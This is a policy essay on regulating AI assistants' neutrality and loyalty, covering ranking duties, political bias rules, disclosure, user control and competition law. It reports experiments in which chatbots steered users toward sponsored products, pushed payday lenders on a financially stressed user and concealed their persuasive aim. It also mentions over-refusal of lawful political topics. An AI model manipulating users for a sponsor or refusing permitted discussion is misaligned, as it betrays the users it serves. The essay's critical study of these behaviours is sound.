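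Germany already applies a non-discrimination duty to the ranking of journalism. Under an agreement among its states that took effect in 2020, search engines and social networks with at least a million monthly users in Germany must publish their main criteria for selecting and ordering content. Those with an especially strong influence on how easily people find journalism may not systematically disadvantage any of it without an objective reason. A German newspaper could therefore complain to a media regulator that a search engine had demoted it unfairly, although it would have no right to a particular place in the results.

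Whether the rule applies to assistants is less clear. It covers services that select and present other people's journalism without combining it into a single offering of their own. A list of links fits that description, but a written answer that merges four newspapers' reports may not. Stanger and Schneier report that in May 2026 a Munich court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing an AI Overview that falsely accused two publishers of running scams. The court refused to treat the summary as other people's content and held Google responsible for it. If the summary is Google's own work under defamation law, Google can argue that it is also Google's own offering under media law.

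The European approach could let governments favour their own speech, which is the risk American judges worry about most. If a law gives extra prominence to media of public value, officials or regulators have to decide which media qualify, and public broadcasters tend to qualify. A government that controlled its broadcaster could use the rule to put its own account of a strike into every assistant's answer. A ban on unjustified discrimination, as in Germany, is less open to this abuse than a list of favoured channels, because it requires a reason for treating newspapers differently and doesn't name any that must appear.

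European companies also have rights to free expression and to conduct a business, so a duty to include every newspaper would probably be disproportionate there too. National laws imposing such a duty may not apply to the largest assistants. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general duties on online platforms based in other EU countries, which are regulated mainly by the country where they are established. On that reasoning, a French law on how assistants treat newspapers might bind Mistral, which is based in Paris, but not Google's subsidiary in Ireland.

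## Commercial equal treatment and political neutrality

A newspaper that no longer appears in an assistant's answers may suspect that the assistant's maker favours a rival with a licensing deal or dislikes the paper's politics. These are separate complaints, one commercial and one political, though people call both a lack of neutrality.

An assistant is commercially neutral if its answers don't depend on what its maker owns or who pays it. It is politically neutral if it doesn't favour a party, an ideology or one side of a public dispute. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) uses "communication bias" to mean the systematic favouring of some social, cultural or political views. This bias can come from training data or from a deliberate decision by the assistant's maker, and an answer can be biased this way without containing anything false.

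An assistant can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose one assistant takes no commissions and owns no travel business, but always blames the Lyon rail strike on the union. It is commercially neutral but politically biased. Another covers the strike fairly, giving the union and the rail operator equal space, but recommends a hotel because the hotel pays it a 15% commission.

### One question, four standards

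An inspector can test for commercial bias by setting the weight on commissions to zero and checking whether the ranking changes. The same test does not work for political bias, because an answer about a public dispute has to give some weight to each argument, so there is no zero setting to compare against.

Suppose a voter asks an assistant whether her city should cap rents. Suppose also that three of the four parties on the council and 60% of residents want a cap, but 80% of housing economists think it would do more harm than good. The assistant has 200 words to answer. It could try to be neutral by giving equal time, following the experts, matching public opinion or refusing to answer.

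| Standard | Words for the cap | Words against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for each side | 100 | 100 |
| Equal time for each party | 150 | 50 |
| Matching expert opinion | 40 | 160 |
| Matching public opinion | 120 | 80 |
| Refusing to answer | 0 | 0 |

If an assistant gives political views equal time, someone must first decide which views to include, and weak arguments get as much room as strong ones. Following the experts avoids the second problem, but on a question such as rent caps, economists can only estimate how a cap would affect the supply of homes. They have no special authority on how much a sitting tenant's security matters compared with a newcomer's chance of finding a flat. If the assistant matches public opinion, it will repeat popular mistakes and change its answer with every poll.

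Refusing political questions requires someone to decide which subjects are too political to discuss, even if refusal looks like the safest option. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025), in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, report that models refuse less often than in 2024 but still block some lawful discussion of abortion rights and Taiwan's sovereignty. When an assistant refuses to answer a voter's question about rents, it also withholds facts that both sides accept.

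An inspector can partially test an assistant's political neutrality by sending it matching requests from opposite sides, such as for the best case for a tax rise and the best case for a tax cut, and comparing the length, tone and quality of the replies. This works when the two requests are alike, but not for a question about which of two mayors has a criminal conviction, since a fair answer may embarrass only one of them.

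### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

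Trump cited embarrassing failures, including a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures. But his definition of neutrality is one-sided. He named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma, listing unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts, but named no dogma from the right. An assistant that accurately summarised research on unconscious bias might satisfy the first principle and still be accused of breaking the second.

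The order is milder than its title suggests, because it covers only what the government buys. Trump wrote in it that the federal government should be reluctant to regulate how privately sold models work. A company can meet the order's requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model.

Agencies have since imposed quite different duties under the order. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include the two principles in new contracts and give their staff a way to report answers that violate them. Vendors must supply basic documents, and an agency may ask for the results of bias tests. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

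The Department of Energy (2026) went further in a procurement letter of the same title. Its contract clause forbids an AI system to "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors must run government-approved bias tests, and the department can withhold payment if they don't correct a failure. The clause also requires accurate answers, which could be impossible to reconcile with the ban on disfavouring any viewpoint. If a party campaigns on the claim that vaccines cause autism, an accurate answer disfavours that party's viewpoint.

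In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, issued a draft clause that named DEI as a dogma and asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. Its June draft dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) points out that the June draft would also let the government run unannounced tests without disclosing its benchmarks in advance.

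The final version of the clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the GSA removed the ban on partisan judgements and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor's written duty is therefore light, but it can lose the government as a customer for almost any reason. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on October 20 a Pentagon official reminded purchasing staff that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract language.

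These terms bind only companies that choose to sell to the government, and a buyer can reasonably ask for a tool that doesn't lecture its staff. But a company that trains one model for all its customers may find it easier to change that model for everyone than to maintain a separate federal version.

### Missouri's letters

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots had answered a request to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst" on antisemitism. He accused the companies of spreading "fake news" by putting Trump at the bottom, according to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*. He also demanded to know whether they had trained their chatbots to produce biased results while advertising them as neutral.

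Bailey threatened to use Missouri's law against deceptive business practices. That law would suit a case in which a company promised honest hotel advice but secretly took commissions, because a court could compare the promise with the payments. A court would need its own idea of a neutral ranking to decide whether a ranking of presidents was deceptive, and the request had asked for an opinion. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasts Bailey's letters, in which he in effect complained that the companies had censored their chatbots too little, with Representative Jim Jordan's campaign against technology companies that he accuses of censoring conservatives.

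The FTC has also taken up the subject, asking on July 1, 2026 for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer users' questions (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026). The FTC has authority over private companies whether or not they sell to the government. Srinivasan wants the same agency to enforce her much narrower "assistant neutrality", so there is a plausible risk that one kind of neutrality will turn into the other.

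### The Dutch voting test

The Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and a chatbot from Mistral before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. It gave them the policy preferences of 1,500 fictitious voters and asked for the three parties that matched each voter best, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It compared the results with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match voters with parties.

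The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), adds that four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a voter's views matched theirs exactly.

That last result is the most damaging. A chatbot that recommends another party to a voter who agrees completely with the Christian Democrats has failed by the voter's own standard, regardless of which party deserves support. The share of first places means little by itself, because it depends on which views the researchers gave their fictitious voters. Unlike most political questions, voting advice has a fairly good baseline, though someone still has to interpret each party's programme.

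A simple test for left-wing or right-wing bias might have missed the problem, because the two leading parties were nearly balanced while several parties between them had almost disappeared from the results. The PVV came first in about 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The privacy watchdog blamed the way chatbots work, including outdated or wrong information and training data that nobody can check, and did not accuse any company of backing a party.

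The authority advised voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on their makers to prevent it, in effect choosing refusal as the standard. It also argued that AI systems giving such advice should meet the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reported that American chatbots were still recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong a year later, shortly before the midterm elections.

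Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt think the Dutch warning resembles Trump's complaint about "woke AI". They ask why a chatbot should have to be more neutral than a newspaper that urges readers to vote a certain way, and how anyone could measure neutrality neutrally. The second question is hard to answer for a ranking of presidents but easier for the Dutch test, because these voters had asked for a match with their own views, whereas a reader who buys a partisan newspaper usually knows what she is getting.

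### How a regulator could come to supervise viewpoints

If a legislature forbids assistants to discriminate against any source "without justification", publishers who feel excluded for their politics will complain, and the regulator will have to decide whether each exclusion was justified. A government that appoints the regulator's leaders can influence which complaints succeed. Companies could also soften their assistants' answers about the governing party to avoid an investigation.

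Governments have already shown interest in using such power. In July 2025 a Turkish court partially blocked Grok over answers it found insulting to President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt cite the case as a warning against vague European duties to reduce "systemic risk", which a less liberal government could interpret as it liked.

Supporters of a non-discrimination duty can reply that a rule limited to ownership and payment would not let a regulator judge the political slant of answers. Inspectors would examine contracts, shareholdings and the factors used in ranking. They could find that a hotel had paid for its position or that a newspaper's licensing deal had raised its ranking, but they would have no authority to ask whether an answer was too favorable to unions.

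This reply works only if the rule is tightly worded. Britain's fair-ranking rule does not include political opinion in its list of forbidden considerations, but a publisher could try to bring a political complaint under its general requirement for "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". A legislature could prevent this by making the list exhaustive and stating that the regulator may not consider viewpoint.

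### A newspaper that blames its politics

Suppose an assistant stops citing a news site in Lyon that campaigns against immigration. The site's editor says the assistant's maker dislikes her politics, and the maker says the site publishes too many false stories.

Under the narrow rule, the regulator checks whether the maker owns or has a contract with a competing outlet, and whether the site would reappear if that information were removed from the system. If it would not, the regulator dismisses the complaint without reading any articles.

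The check is harder if the maker uses an accuracy score. Suppose it trained the scoring system on examples of reliable journalism taken mostly from newspapers it had deals with. The contracts would then affect the ranking through what looks like a measure of quality. An inspector could still discover this from the training records and require a new score trained on examples chosen without regard to contracts. She would not have to decide whether the Lyon site was accurate, but whoever chose the new examples would.

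Under a broader rule that required an objective reason for excluding the site, the regulator would have to test the maker's explanation. It could start by checking whether the maker applied the same standard to other sites. If courts had found 12 of the site's last 1,000 articles false, and the assistant still cited a left-wing site with 15 such articles, inaccuracy would look like an excuse. The explanation would be more believable if the left-wing site had two.

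But few false stories reach a court. Counting published corrections would give more data, but it would punish newspapers that admit their mistakes. For most disputed articles, the regulator would have to decide for itself whether, say, a claim about immigrants and crime was false, misleading or merely unwelcome. It would then be supervising viewpoints, however careful its staff were. Even a consistently applied accuracy rule might exclude more sites on one side of politics if that side published more errors, and that side would probably call the result biased.

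The reply therefore holds in the hard case, but the narrow rule gives the publisher no remedy if the maker did exclude the site for its politics. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent a legislature from providing one anyway. The site's readers could switch to another assistant if they knew what was missing and could easily reach a good alternative. Kuenzler and Schmid want competition policy to complement rules on content, and Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt prefer a wide choice of models to any official definition of balance. Both positions give some political support to duties that open phones and messaging apps to rival assistants, because these duties can widen the range of views available without anyone judging an answer.

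Commercial and political bias can also overlap. Elon Musk controls both Grok and the social network X. If Grok favoured posts on X over similar material elsewhere, a regulator could treat this as ordinary self-preferencing, but stopping it might also change the political slant of Grok's answers. A regulator hostile to Musk could investigate Grok first and most often while leaving a friendlier company alone, even if every finding was correct. Auditing all large assistants on a schedule fixed in advance would make such selective enforcement harder.

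## Duties other than equal treatment

A user may not want a neutral assistant. A traveller who asks for a hotel would probably prefer an assistant that takes her side, as a good travel agent does, even if some hotels think that unfair. Several legal scholars would therefore impose a duty of loyalty on the assistant's maker. This duty would protect the user, whereas equal treatment mainly protects the publishers and sellers who want to reach her.

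### Loyalty to the user

A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or a doctor, who must put another person's interests first because that person has to trust them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, applied the idea to online companies in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). He explained in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015) that such companies encourage people to trust them but keep their operations secret, so users can't check what happens to their information. He would give these "information fiduciaries" duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though possibly lighter ones than a doctor's.

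Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, apply the duty of loyalty to AI agents that shop for users. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and pays $450 because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, even though the user stayed within her budget and may never learn of the lower price.

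A ban on giving weight to payments would also cover that purchase. A duty of loyalty goes further in some ways, because an assistant could treat every seller alike and still flatter a lonely user to keep her talking. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats a developer's interest in keeping users engaged as a conflict of interest, and therefore a breach of loyalty, even if no one is harmed. But a duty of loyalty does not help the Lyon newspaper whose reporting the assistant summarises, since the summary may serve the user well.

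The best-known objections to information fiduciary duties come from Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They argue that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders as long as only advertisers pay. Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that directors must obey the law whatever shareholders would prefer. That answers the legal point, but the company would still have a reason to comply as little as possible.

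The conflict is milder for assistants because some users pay. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,999 American users in which 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's had a paid plan. Most people still use free versions, though, and OpenAI now shows ads to some of them.

Khan and Pozen also argued that Facebook provides access to a network, whereas lawyers give individual advice. This objection is much weaker against an AI assistant, which does advise people individually. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks Balkin's proposal never became law because users don't delegate much to platforms. People do delegate tasks to AI systems that companies market as advisers or agents. Marks would let courts decide case by case whether a system had invited that kind of trust. If it had, the duty of loyalty would forbid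 kickbacks, regardless of the terms of service.

Balkin believes governments could enforce fiduciary duties without violating the First Amendment, but Khan and Pozen doubt that the Supreme Court would agree.

Their most persuasive objection is that the harm comes mainly from large companies' dominance and advertising business, and that a fiduciary law could reduce support for stronger measures. Balkin accepts that competition law is needed as well. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he proposed that, to keep their legal immunities, companies should also let other applications interoperate with theirs and let regulators inspect their algorithms. Without conditions like these, making Gemini perfectly loyal to its users would not help a rival assistant that couldn't use the phone's microphone.

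Legislators have shown some interest in a duty of loyalty. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, which tracks state legislation, lists a 2025 North Carolina bill under "Duty of Loyalty".

### Agent advocates

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, have less confidence in a legal duty than in changing who controls the assistant. A platform agent, in their terms, serves the company that runs it and may favour that company's products or partners. An agent advocate would represent only the user. It could run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see and control what it did with her data.

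"Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents" predicts that assistants controlled by platforms will prevail by default over advocates, which are controlled by their users, because the large companies already have the users, the data and the money. To prevent this, the paper calls for public investment in computing power and open models, shared technical standards, and competition rules, which it compares to net neutrality, that stop platforms from shutting advocates out. An advocate that Amazon blocks can't shop there for its user, however loyal it is, so this version of loyalty depends on platforms having a duty to give assistants equal access.

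Kapoor and colleagues concede that people may find platform agents more convenient, and that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably loyal. A company that starts by selling advocates may also find it can earn more from sellers. The user would be safest running an open model on her own device, but Kapoor and colleagues think this will be technically infeasible for some time. They still think any movement towards advocates would help.

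That is reasonable, but somebody, perhaps users, has to pay for an assistant that earns nothing from advertisers or sellers. When Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical plans, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. But people don't always pay what they say they would, and privacy is only part of loyalty.

### A shop the user never wants to see

Suppose a user tells her assistant never to show her a certain online shoe shop, because it once refused to take back a faulty pair. Later she asks for walking boots. The assistant leaves the shop out, as she asked, although it sells a suitable pair for €90 and the next cheapest pair costs €130. The assistant would have listed the shop first for anyone else looking for the same boots, and the shop complains of unequal treatment.

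A law requiring equal exposure for every suitable shop would make the complaint succeed, and the user would lose control of her own assistant. If the law forbade only giving weight to ownership and payment, the complaint would fail, because neither played any part. It could also fail under a broader duty of equal treatment that accepted the user's instruction as a legitimate reason for treating shops differently.

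That exception would be easy to abuse. The assistant's maker could put a "hide this shop" button only beside shops that paid no commission, or treat a user's complaint about slow delivery as an instruction to hide the shop permanently. A regulator would have to check that the user gave the instruction and that every shop was equally easy to hide.

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, raises the question of whether loyalty means obeying a person or acting in their best interests. Obeying this user costs her €40, but if the assistant showed her the shop anyway, it would overrule a decision that was hers to make.

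*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) suggests that a fiduciary assistant should behave like a responsible adviser, who may warn someone about the risks of gambling without refusing to discuss it. Similarly, the assistant could mention that a shop on a user's blocked list is €40 cheaper and leave the choice to her. She should be able to turn off such messages if she finds them annoying.

### Disclosure

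Disclosure is meant to help people who don't know that someone has paid to influence them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested it in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, with 2,012 people choosing an e-book. They picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to be "sponsored". When a search engine placed those books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot had instructions to promote them, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label to the chatbot reduced this to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. People did become better at spotting which books the chatbot was promoting.

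Sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books should have been as good as the others on average, and people may have lost little by choosing them. But a traveller steered to a hotel that charges more to cover its commission would lose money.

In the experiment, order also mattered much less than persuasion. When the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than when people used the search engine. A rule that covered only the order of results would have missed most of the steering. Order probably matters more when an answer names four hotels and leaves out the rest.

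A more specific disclosure worked better in another experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. Without any disclosure, people's support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them that they were talking to an AI, as EU law has required companies to do since August 2026, made no meaningful difference because almost everyone already knew. But when people saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

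The experiments covered different subjects, so the fuller disclosure may not be the whole explanation. "We told this assistant to recommend Hotel C, which pays us 15%" would probably still help a traveller more than the word "Sponsored". Even with the fuller disclosure, about half of the persuasive effect remained.

Disclosing sources addresses a different harm by letting readers check an answer, but Pew found that few people click the source links in Google's AI summaries. Neither kind of disclosure shows users what the assistant left out or gives an omitted hotel or newspaper any remedy.

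### Control over sources

Another approach is to let users choose the sources and kinds of recommendation they want. This addresses the harm of an assistant imposing its maker's preferences on everyone. It also avoids some of the trouble with political neutrality, because users can pick their own mix of newspapers and no regulator has to define a balanced one.

Evidence suggests that a simple form of user control can reduce sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as travel assistants with sponsors. The models had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much as the other. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

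However, the models were given both flights, whereas an assistant searching the web could leave the cheaper one out of the table. The user also has to think to ask, and people in difficulty may not. When a simulated user described money troubles and the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials and the ten open models in 958 out of 1,000. Maier and colleagues expect neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites to solve this problem.

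A permanent setting would be easier to use than a carefully worded request, if the assistant followed it. In the French IMPACTIA study, three services largely ignored requests for particular sources. The law could require assistants to respect a user's preferences where suitable material exists, and a regulator could test this by choosing a newspaper in the settings and counting how often the assistant cites it. User control would still do little to help a new newspaper that nobody has heard of, and it would let people exclude every source they disagree with.

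### Moving history and preferences

Portability addresses the harm of lock-in by letting a user take her history and preferences to another assistant. After several years, an assistant may have a record of what she eats, how she travels and what worries her, while a new one starts with nothing. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that this will make switching difficult and concentrate the market, and that strong portability rights would weaken the effect. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction on assistants.

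Many people do not yet seem locked in to one assistant. In Zou's survey, four in five users had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Among a smaller, technically minded group in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% used just one. But trying a second assistant is easier than giving up the first. In the month before Zou's survey, 86% of users had used ChatGPT and 77% Gemini, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for only 25%.

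*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) points out that downloading personal data is cumbersome, so few people may bother. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will soon do this work, and that lock-in that comes only from the effort of moving will disappear. That is plausible, but an agent can move only what the old assistant exports. A file of past conversations may not include what the assistant inferred from them, such as that the user dislikes early flights. A useful portability duty would also cover those inferences, in a format that other assistants could read.

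Portability creates a privacy risk, because one AI company could end up with information that a user had previously spread among many. It also doesn't remove a rival's other disadvantages. For example, a new assistant with the user's full history still can't send messages for her if her phone's maker won't allow it.

### Ordinary competition law

Competition law addresses cases where a dominant company excludes rivals, and it sometimes works quickly. Italy issued an interim order against Meta's ban on rival assistants on WhatsApp about two months after Meta announced the ban, whereas the Google Shopping case took more than a decade. Interim orders work best when a company abruptly withdraws access that rivals already had, because the authority can order the company to restore it. A gradual change in a ranking is much harder to prove and to reverse.

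Even if the rules on dominant companies were enforced quickly, they would not cover many practices. For example, a company whose assistant had 5% of the market could sell recommendations to the highest bidder without breaking those rules. Consumer law might apply if the company deceived its users, but a hotel left out of the recommendations would probably have no claim.

### Whether duties are premature

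ICLE's argument that the market is changing too fast to predict counts against most new duties, not just those on phone makers. ICLE adds that AI models have weaker network effects than social media. A person gains little from others using the same model, so the market is less likely to settle on one winner. New companies keep raising large sums, and Google's and Meta's enormous stores of data did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from growing. ICLE accepts that regulators can also act too late, but worries that early rules would discourage experiments.

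The argument against waiting is that a few companies can become entrenched before regulators act. In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) partly blame slow regulation for letting a few companies consolidate power over the web. Google still has more than 80% of the search market. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with Bing showed that defaults can last even when people have alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues expect an assistant's knowledge of its user to strengthen this effect.

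Under an agreement announced in January 2026, Apple will build its next models, including those behind a more personalised Siri, on Google's Gemini models. This makes the worry more concrete, because Google's technology will then underlie the built-in assistants on both main phone systems, however many rivals the app stores offer.

ChatGPT's recent loss of market share to Gemini gives each side some support. Users' accumulated history with ChatGPT did not protect its share, but the main winner was Google, which controls Android and Chrome. The argument that duties are premature is therefore stronger for the answers assistants give than for access to assistants through operating systems and browsers.

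A legislature can repeal a bad rule, or set it to expire, more easily than it can undo the habits of a hundred million users. This is a reason to act early when a duty costs companies little and leaves them free to change their products. It is a poor reason for detailed rules about answers, which would be expensive from the start and might be out of date within three years.

### Comparing the costs

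Nobody has measured the costs of all these duties for assistants. The table gives rough judgements.

| Duty | Compliance | Quality filtering | Frozen designs | Protection of incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment in answers | High, because of audits and complaints | Weaker if makers fear demoting bad sites | High if makers must justify each change | High without a size threshold |
| Loyalty | Uncertain until courts define it | Little risk | Low, because the standard is broad | Moderate, because large firms can afford lawsuits |
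| Disclosure | Low for payments, high for explaining every omission | Little risk | Moderate, since screen labels don't suit speech | Low for simple labels |
| User control | Moderate | Weaker for users who choose poor sources | Moderate, since new products must keep the settings | Low |
| Portability | Moderate, because transfers must be secure | Little risk | Moderate if the law fixes a data format | Low, and it may help newcomers |
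| Competition enforcement | High for companies under investigation, low for others | Little risk | Low in most cases | Low, because it targets dominant companies |

Compliance costs can protect incumbents because they can take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If an annual audit cost €2 million, it would take 0.002% of revenue at a company that earned €100 billion a year and 20% at one that earned €10 million. A size threshold could exempt the smaller company, but it would give companies just below the threshold a reason not to grow.

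The damage to quality filtering depends mainly on who bears the burden of proof. If an assistant's maker had to justify every demotion, it might leave a fraudulent shop in its answers to avoid a dispute. If the shop had to prove that payment or ownership affected its position, the maker could remove a fraudulent shop at once, but an honest shop would find it harder to prove favouritism.

Rules about presentation are the most likely to keep designs from changing. A law requiring a label beside each sponsored hotel would make little sense for an assistant that books a room without showing any options, but a ban on accepting money to favour one hotel over another would still apply.
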